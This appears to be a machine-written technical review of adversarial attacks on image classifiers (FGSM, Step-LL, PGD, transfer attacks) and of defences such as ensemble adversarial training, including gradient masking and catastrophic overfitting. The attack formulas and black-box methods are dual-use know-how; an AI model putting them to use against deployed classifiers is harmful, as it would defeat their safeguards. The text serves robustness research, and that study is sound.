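# Ensemble adversarial training and stochastic activation pruning: what the two defences achieved, and how gradient masking undermined confidence in them

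## What is an adversarial example, and when does a defence work?

Ensemble adversarial training and stochastic activation pruning are two methods for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a classifier get them wrong. Both methods appeared in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The first trains a neural network partly on altered images made for other networks, and its authors claimed protection only against attackers who cannot see inside the network. The second randomly sets some of a network's internal signals to zero while the network is in use, and its authors reported protection against attackers who can see inside. Later attacks overcame much of the protection reported for the first method and practically all of that reported for the second. A large part of the explanation is gradient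 masking, in which an attack fails because it lacks useful directions for changing the input, even though slightly altered inputs that fool the network still exist.

### Budgets and a worked example

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (or three, if the image is in colour). Both defences take "slightly" to mean that no number in the list changes by more than a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and the ℓ∞ norm of a list is its largest entry in absolute size. The attacker may change every pixel within this limit. The rule is a convention, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) noted in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that robustness in this sense is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

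Tiny changes to many inputs can have a large effect because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and answers according to the sign of the total. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε, the most the budget allows, can move the total by ε·m·n.

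For example, a classifier might give each of its 1,000 inputs a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and answer "yes" when the weighted total is above zero. An image with a total of +0.3 gets a "yes". An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.05 lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, and the answer becomes "no". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the total by about 0.016, so a classifier can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

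### Three attacks and the min-max objective

An attacker can treat a neural network as linear for small changes to the input image, even though the network is nonlinear. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of image x. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

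The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that its sign indicates:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the worst possible change for the linear classifier above, but for a deep network it is a guess based on a single measurement.

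Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a variant that aims at a particular wrong answer, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability (y_LL). The single-step least-likely-class method, or Step-LL, moves every pixel so as to lower the loss for that class, and has no need of the true label:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

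Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run from a random point inside the budget. PGD takes more computation than FGSM, since every step needs another pass through the network, but it can follow a loss that curves.

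The same work by Mądry and colleagues gives the usual statement of what a defence should achieve:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The defender chooses weights that minimise the average loss (the outer minimisation) when the attacker gives every image the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows (the inner maximisation). Adversarial training pursues this objective directly. It generates adversarial examples against the current weights, adjusts the weights to classify them correctly, and repeats. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training has to use an attack that approximates it, and a weak attack approximates it poorly.

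### Pixel scales

This literature uses two scales for budgets. A digital image usually stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many programs rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 before passing them to a network. Kurakin and colleagues always gave ε on the 0 to 255 scale. Tramèr and colleagues used the 0 to 1 scale and wrote their budget as a fraction, 16/256. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) calls the budget λ and gives it on the 0 to 255 scale. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which describes an attack on the pruning defence, uses the 0 to 1 scale, where its budget of 0.031 is the same as 8/256.

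| Experiment | Budget as published | 0 to 255 scale | 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training, ImageNet | 16/256 | 16 | 0.063 |
| Stochastic activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | λ from 1 to 64 | 1 to 64 | 0.004 to 0.25 |
| Later attack on activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 8 | 0.031 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 0.031 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, MNIST | 0.3 | about 77 | 0.3 |

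ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after changes of that size. However, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so that no classifier could tell them apart.

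### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the defence. If the defence makes random choices while the network is running, the attacker knows how it makes them but not what they will be on a given run. Athalye and colleagues used this definition. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but has two main ways to attack without them.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. This often works because networks with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. An attacker can also send queries to the target and learn from its outputs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes one such method, the Boundary Attack, which uses the target's final decisions and needs no gradients.

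The two can also be combined. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used the target model to label a set of synthetic images, trained a substitute network on those labels and then ran FGSM on the substitute. With 800 queries, they made a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of their altered images and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Black-box attackers therefore differ a good deal. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such attacks, sorts them by how detailed the target's outputs are, whether the attacker can send queries, and what other data the attacker has.

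A white-box attacker should never do worse than a black-box one, because someone who holds the weights can ignore them, train a surrogate and run a transfer attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD shows the expected order. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under white-box PGD with 20 steps. Its accuracy was 64.2% when 7-step PGD perturbations came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images. If a published table shows lower accuracy under black-box attack than under white-box attack, the white-box attack was not as strong as it could have been.

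### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget; the error rate is the remainder. Defenders want to know the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer, but an attack only searches for perturbations that cause errors. Finding one proves that the input is vulnerable, whereas finding none may mean either that none exists or that the search was poor. Because the input counts as robust in both of the latter cases, measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but never lower.

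A network's accuracy can be far lower under an iterated attack than under a single-step one. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on Step-LL examples and attacked it with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Its accuracy was 73.9% under Step-LL, hardly lower than on clean images, but 1.5% under the iterated form of the same attack, with steps of one pixel value. Testing with Step-LL alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 72 percentage points.

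A stronger attack can only lower the bound, and it is hard to know whether a stronger one exists. Mądry and colleagues offered some evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but this does not cover attacks that work without gradients. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation of a given size can succeed, which gives a lower bound on robustness. Neither ensemble adversarial training nor stochastic activation pruning has such a proof, so all claims about their robustness rest on failed attacks. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack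 can succeed.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because the gradient is useless. One line of code can cause this in the linear classifier from the worked example. Suppose the classifier turns its total into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, and someone multiplies the total by 1,000 first. Its answer for each image is unchanged, so the perturbation of 0.05 still flips its answer for the original image. But the total for that image is now 300 instead of 0.3, and the probability of the wrong answer is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss becomes zero too. FGSM then has no gradient sign to use, and PGD never leaves its starting point, whether that is the original image or a random point near it, so the classifier appears robust in the test.

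This happens in practice, even unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, reports zero gradients in ordinary trained networks whose outputs had reached complete confidence, and attributes them to the limits of floating-point numbers.

Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" in their work on substitute networks, for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". A robust network has few or no adversarial examples within the budget, whereas a network with masked gradients does have them, but its gradients do not lead to them. An attack that relies on those gradients fails in both cases, so its failure alone does not show that a network is robust.

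An attack that uses gradients from another network can succeed where an attack on the defended network's own gradients mostly fails. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when it used the network's own gradients, and on 38.54% when it used a substitute network's gradients. The first attack is white-box and the second is black-box, so the first should have succeeded more often. With a training budget of 0.3, the two figures were 0.91% and 1.31%, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger perturbations stops the black-box attack. Since FGSM was the only attack in that comparison, the low figures are weak evidence of robustness.

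The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method first trains a network whose logits (the raw scores for the classes) are divided by a constant T, the "temperature", before being converted to probabilities. It then trains a second network, using the same T, to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and resets T to 1 when the second network is put to use. On MNIST, the defence cut the success rate of the researchers' attack from 95.89% to 0.45%, and they attributed the gain to gradients that were smaller by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

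Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the reason to the temperature, T. A network trained with its logits divided by a T of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes, much as in the linear example. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, made two other small changes to the attack and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against a network without distillation. They acknowledged that this comparison slightly favours the attacker of distilled networks, but it gives no sign that the defence helped. In a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

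Black-box attacks supported the same conclusion. Papernot and colleagues had already found that FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network, but that examples it produced on an undistilled substitute fooled the distilled network. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that transfer can get past any defence that hinders the attacker's search without correcting the wrong predictions. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that the original method destroyed the gradients instead of reducing the network's errors.

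Gradient masking can arise in two ways. It can be learned during adversarial training, when the weights may settle where the gradient near each training image points in a direction that doesn't help an attacker, because this lowers the training loss as effectively as real robustness would. This is unintended, and another training run or a different attack during training might avoid it. Masking can also follow from the construction of the defence, whatever the weights are. Athalye and colleagues reserved the term obfuscated gradients for this second case. Their examples include operations with no usable derivative, very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes, and randomness at test time, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Stochastic activation pruning is in the last group. Tramèr and colleagues developed ensemble adversarial training to remedy learned masking,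 which they had found in networks trained on single-step attacks.

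## Why did training on single-step attacks give misleading robustness?

Single-step attacks appealed to people defending large networks because each training example needs only one extra gradient. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines to train their ImageNet classifier, Inception v3. They replaced half the images in every batch of 32 with Step-LL versions and drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each one, since a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget. The trained network reached 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3, and the training lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.8 percentage points. Training on multi-step examples took far more computation and brought no benefit.

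Kurakin and colleagues knew that a multi-step attack defeated this network, but they found that multi-step examples transfer to other networks less often than single-step ones. An attacker without access to the network's weights would therefore do best with a single-step attack, which the network seemed to resist.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this reasoning and found that it failed. The network's error rate was 26.6% under white-box Step-LL but 36.3% when the Step-LL examples came from a different network, so an attacker with less knowledge of the network caused more errors. An early version of their paper shows that most of the apparent gain from training applied only to perturbations computed from the network's own gradient. Training cut the error rate under white-box Step-LL from 69.7% to 26.8%, but only from 43.8% to 36.5% on examples made with another network, Inception v4.

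### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training is meant to minimise the loss at the worst perturbation in the budget. Single-step training minimises something else:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, x+\delta_1(\theta,x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ₁ is the perturbation that the single-step attack computes from the current weights. The weights θ appear twice because they determine both how the network classifies the altered image and which altered image the attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. It can resist every perturbation within the budget, as intended, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there poorly predicts the loss in the rest of the region, and the attack produces a harmless perturbation. They called the second outcome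 a degenerate minimum. To avoid it, they computed some of the training perturbations on other networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter.

An image with a single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let the budget be ε = 1 and let the loss depend on the perturbation δ as follows:

$$\ell(\delta) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - 0.1\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \le 0.1 \\ 0.09 + 5\,(\delta - 0.1) & \text{if } \delta > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

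At δ = 0 the loss is 0.1 and the slope is −0.1. Because the slope is negative, FGSM moves the full budget to the left, to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.2. The worst perturbation is at the other end, δ = 1, where the loss is 4.59.

A second network might have a loss of 0.1 − 0.1δ over the entire interval, which makes it robust because its loss never exceeds 0.2. But both networks have the same slope at δ = 0, so FGSM takes the same step on each and reaches the same loss of 0.2. Training on FGSM examples therefore does not favour the robust network over the fragile one.

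A small random move before the gradient step can reveal the difference. Tramèr and colleagues built this into an attack called R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the remainder on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

The first formula moves each pixel up or down by α with equal probability. In the example, α = 0.5, so the random step goes to δ = +0.5 half the time. The slope there is +5, so the gradient step continues to δ = 1, where the loss is 4.59. The other half of the time, the random step goes to −0.5 and the gradient step ends at −1, as FGSM did. R+Step-LL is the same attack aimed at the least likely class. Both attacks still need only one gradient.

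### Measurements on the trained networks

To find out which minimum training had reached, Tramèr and colleagues divided the loss from a single-step attack by the highest loss that a much stronger attack could find. An attack that found the worst perturbation would score 100%. In the one-pixel example the ratio is 0.2/4.59, or about 4%. For an ordinary Inception v3 on ImageNet it was 19%, and for the one trained on Step-LL it was 7%. The paper describes the attack as getting "within" 19% of the optimum loss, but a smaller number here means a weaker attack.

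They also compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations. Step-LL adversarial training reduced their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, from 0.13 to 0.02. It also increased the average gradient size from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out the explanation that applied to defensive distillation, where the gradient had almost vanished. The gradients instead pointed in directions that didn't help an attacker.

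The randomised attack gave more direct evidence. The table shows error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256, with half the budget spent on the random step. The last column gives error rates for an attack that takes two gradient steps.

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
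| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Adding a random first step to the attack raised the error rate of the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 by 38 points, compared with 10 points for the ordinary Inception v3. On the Step-LL-trained network, a random first step was even more effective than one along the gradient, so the local gradient was less effective than a random direction. On the larger Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were still the better attack, so the severity of the masking varies between networks.

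Step-LL perturbations made on the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 were weaker, so the network's apparent robustness did not come simply from learning to recognise them. They gave the undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those made on an ordinary Inception v3. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues ran FGSM with a budget of 1, which replaces the digit completely with the signs of the gradient. An adversarially trained network still classified 43% of the resulting images correctly, and in many cases the gradient traced the outline of the digit.

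Kurakin and colleagues had found that their networks trained on FGSM were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, a related effect they named label leaking. They believed that the network learned to infer the true label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses that label to compute it. They found that the effect vanished with attacks that do not use the label, which is one reason to prefer Step-LL. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this, having found label leaking without true labels too. It offers a simpler explanation: after single-step training, a step along the gradient's sign can lower the loss over a range of small budgets. If so, some label leaking is the same effect as the degenerate minimum.

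Masking also affected some images much more than others. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that lined up with the gradient and fooled the network. At maximum perturbation sizes of 10 or more on the 0 to 255 scale, about 80% of images had no such perturbation on the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, while most of the others had at least 90. Average robust accuracy doesn't show this split between images where following the gradient fails to fool the network and images where almost any direction related to the gradient succeeds.

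The same pattern held on MNIST, where FGSM training lowered the ratio of single-step to multi-step loss in all five designs that Tramèr and colleagues tried, and to 0% in two of them. The ratio fell only to 16% in a plain stack of fully connected layers, whose loss stayed close to linear. Randomly deleting parts of the input during training also limited the drop in one design, where the ratio fell to 8% instead of 1%. The deletions did little for the other designs, and the researchers left them out of their ImageNet work because earlier research had found that they reduce accuracy there.

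### Training on the randomised attack

Because a random step exposes the masking, Tramèr and colleagues tried including that step in training, on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The network reached over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Training had again lowered the loss on the attack it used without making the network robust to a stronger one.

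Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a different random step could work. In training, Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM started each pixel at a fixed distance from its original value, then moved it by the rest of the budget. Wong and colleagues instead chose each pixel's starting point uniformly from the full range the budget allowed, took a longer gradient step, and moved any pixel that exceeded the budget back to its limit. They trained each variant ten times on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The figures below are average accuracies under PGD, with standard deviations.

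| Starting point | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance of 0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6 ± 36.1% |
| Fixed distance of 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5 ± 32.5% |
| Uniform within 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9 ± 10.4% |
| Uniform within 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2 ± 0.8% |

The standard deviation for R+FGSM is larger than its mean, so some runs must have produced fairly robust networks and others networks with almost no robustness. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported is well within that spread, and another run might have done much better or worse.

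Since single-step training had misled people before, the high PGD accuracy in the last row needed further support. Wong and colleagues checked small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, whose results gradient masking can't inflate. They proved that a network trained with their version of FGSM had no adversarial examples within a budget of 0.1 for 96.8% of test images, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. However, they had trained the networks at a budget of 0.3, where exact verification took too long, and the method wasn't feasible on larger datasets.

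On CIFAR-10, small choices in FGSM training had a large effect on robustness. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM training without a random start gave 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Adding a uniform random start and using a step of 10/255 raised accuracy under PGD to 46.1%, with training taking 12 minutes. PGD training with the same speed improvements reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. But when Wong and colleagues increased the FGSM step to 16/255, robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

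### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that the networks that finished at zero had first become fairly robust, then lost all their accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The term is slightly misleading. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weaker attack used in training, not to the training images as in ordinary overfitting, and that the collapse appears on training and test images alike.

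Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. To see what had changed, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget around it:

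$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

If the loss is linear throughout the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been an adequate training attack.

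This adds to the account by Tramèr and colleagues, who described networks only after training. Single-step training can make a network robust at first and reach the degenerate minimum later. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also explained that training starts well because the loss is close to linear at first, and that it becomes less linear during training. They proved that a large enough simple network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained network of the kind they used on CIFAR-10.

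A collapse can also happen in a shallow network. The researchers produced one in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each of which responds to a small visual pattern. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting them to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find a single responsible filter in deep networks.

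### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. Without it, or with the random step in R+FGSM, each pixel changes by either nothing or the full budget, so the network never learns about values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD perturbations after extending every pixel's change to the full budget. The resulting network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the in-between values were unnecessary.

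They proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values and a gradient step of size α, they proved that its expected Euclidean length satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With the recommended α = 1.25ε, the bound is about 0.89·ε√d, whereas plain FGSM always moves by ε√d. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. In support of this, plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 gave 36.4% robust accuracy, while cutting the step to 7/255 without adding randomness gave 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. All three figures come from runs that stopped before any collapse.

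But perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, because R+FGSM was much less reliable than the most successful variant in the MNIST comparison, even though its perturbations were probably shorter. If the random and gradient steps in R+FGSM are unrelated, half the pixels end up where they started and half at the edge of the budget, which gives a typical length of about 0.71·ε√d. By the bound above, the length for the MNIST variant is at most 0.82·ε√d.

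*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another reason, which is that random starts help a network recover from a collapse after it has begun. One of its experiments used plain FGSM training and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network relapsed several times but ended up robust.

The random start only postpones the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

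Their ImageNet results fit the CIFAR-10 pattern less well. At budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, even plain FGSM training did not collapse. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had seen elsewhere. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

### Recent work on the cause

Recent papers connect the collapse with changes in what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. Both descriptions are compatible with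 the degenerate minimum, but the loss of shared features could be either a cause or an effect of the collapse.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has better evidence on the order of events. Shortly before the collapse, a few training perturbations begin to lower the loss they are supposed to raise, much as the 2017 work on label leaking had found. Penalizing these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation, which suggests that they contribute to it.

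*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the collapse most closely. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Weak multi-step attacks did not reveal the failure either, and accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%.

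At each save, Pan also kept a running average of the weights over recent training, and this averaged network stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does nothing to bring them back. Likewise, the robust and fragile networks in the one-pixel example had identical FGSM losses.

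The small change in training loss may be partly an effect of the setup. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw accuracy under FGSM double during the collapse, which ought to lower the training loss considerably. Pan trained with label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for correct answers and so makes relative changes look smaller. Pan's account is also better at explaining why a network fails to regain robustness than why it loses it. His argument for random drift assumes that nothing pushes the weights consistently in one direction, and he acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training.

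### How well the cures work

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same networks and data. Their main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

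| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT (single-step) | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

The best single-step methods come close to PGD training in less than half the time. But the 37.3% for plain FGSM overstates its robustness, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images, which selects a point in training before the collapse. This check can still miss a collapse. The method ELLE averaged 50.7% under 10-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If one run in three collapsed and PGD didn't detect it, that would produce figures like these.

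*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a remedy that needs less compute and adapts the norm of the attack to the gradient. The paper reports that this method takes 1.02 times the compute of plain FGSM training. Its best AutoAttack accuracy in a common benchmark, 49.62% on CIFAR-10, comes from a version that adds a noisy start and an extra penalty, so the 1.02 figure does not apply to that result.

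Pan's fix uses the averaged weights. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images and, if it has dropped too far below its best value, replaces the current weights with the average. Pan applied this to a single-step method with penalties similar to NuAT's. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too. It also needs a multi-step attack to detect the collapse, which doesn't show up in the single-step loss.

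## How does ensemble adversarial training work, and what did it achieve?

Ensemble adversarial training keeps the single-step attack but computes most of the training perturbations on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradient, so it can lower its loss on the altered images only by classifying them correctly.

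### The training procedure

The defender first chooses one or more networks that already perform the same task. These fixed networks never change. Training the new network then repeats four steps for every batch of images:

1. Choose a source at random, either the new network or one of the fixed ones.
2. Replace half the images in the batch with Step-LL versions computed on the source.
3. Pass the whole batch through the new network and compute its loss against the correct labels.
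4. Adjust the new network's weights, and no others, to lower that loss.

Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks this way. ResNet is another family of image classifiers, and the number in brackets is how many layers the network has.

| New network | Fixed networks | Total sources |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50) | 3 |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50), Inception ResNet v2 | 4 |
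| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 3 |

Other papers often call the two Inception v3 networks "ens3" and "ens4". The number in each label includes the new network as a source, so ens4 was trained with three fixed networks. In both cases, one fixed network was an ordinary network of the same design as the new one.

With three sources, a third of the altered images come from the network being trained, and with four, a quarter do. Summaries of the method often leave this out. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the perturbations are made independently of the network being trained, which is true only of those from the fixed networks.

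### Why fixed networks discourage masking

The difference from ordinary single-step training is visible in the loss. Let θ be the new network's weights, θ₁ to θₙ₋₁ the weights of the fixed networks, and δ₁ the single-step perturbation, as before. For an altered image, the average loss over the n sources is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_1(\theta,x),\,y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_1(\theta_i,x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

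In the first term, θ determines both the perturbation and the model's answer, which allowed training to reach the degenerate minimum. In the remaining terms, the perturbation depends only on fixed weights.

In the one-pixel example from the previous section, a fragile network and a robust one had the same slope at the original image, so FGSM moved both to δ = −1, where both had a loss of 0.2. If a fixed network's loss rises to the right at this image, FGSM on that network gives δ = 1, where the fragile network has a loss of 4.59 and the robust one a loss of 0. Training on that perturbation strongly favours the robust network. But if the fixed network's loss rose to the left, its perturbation would be δ = −1, and training would again favour neither network.

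The method therefore works only if perturbations that fool the fixed networks also tend to fool the new one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another review, describes transferred examples as a good approximation of the worst perturbation within the budget. The measurements suggest that the approximation is rough. Step-LL perturbations made on Inception ResNet v2 gave an ordinary Inception v3 an error rate of 42.1%, about half the 86.3% from two steps along its own gradient. Transferred perturbations are useful in training mainly because the new network can't make them weaker.

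Tramèr and colleagues also considered training on a stronger attack, as Mądry and colleagues did, but this would have taken a lot of compute on ImageNet. Another option was to train a second network to generate the perturbations, but they expected this to need careful tuning to keep either network from overpowering the other.

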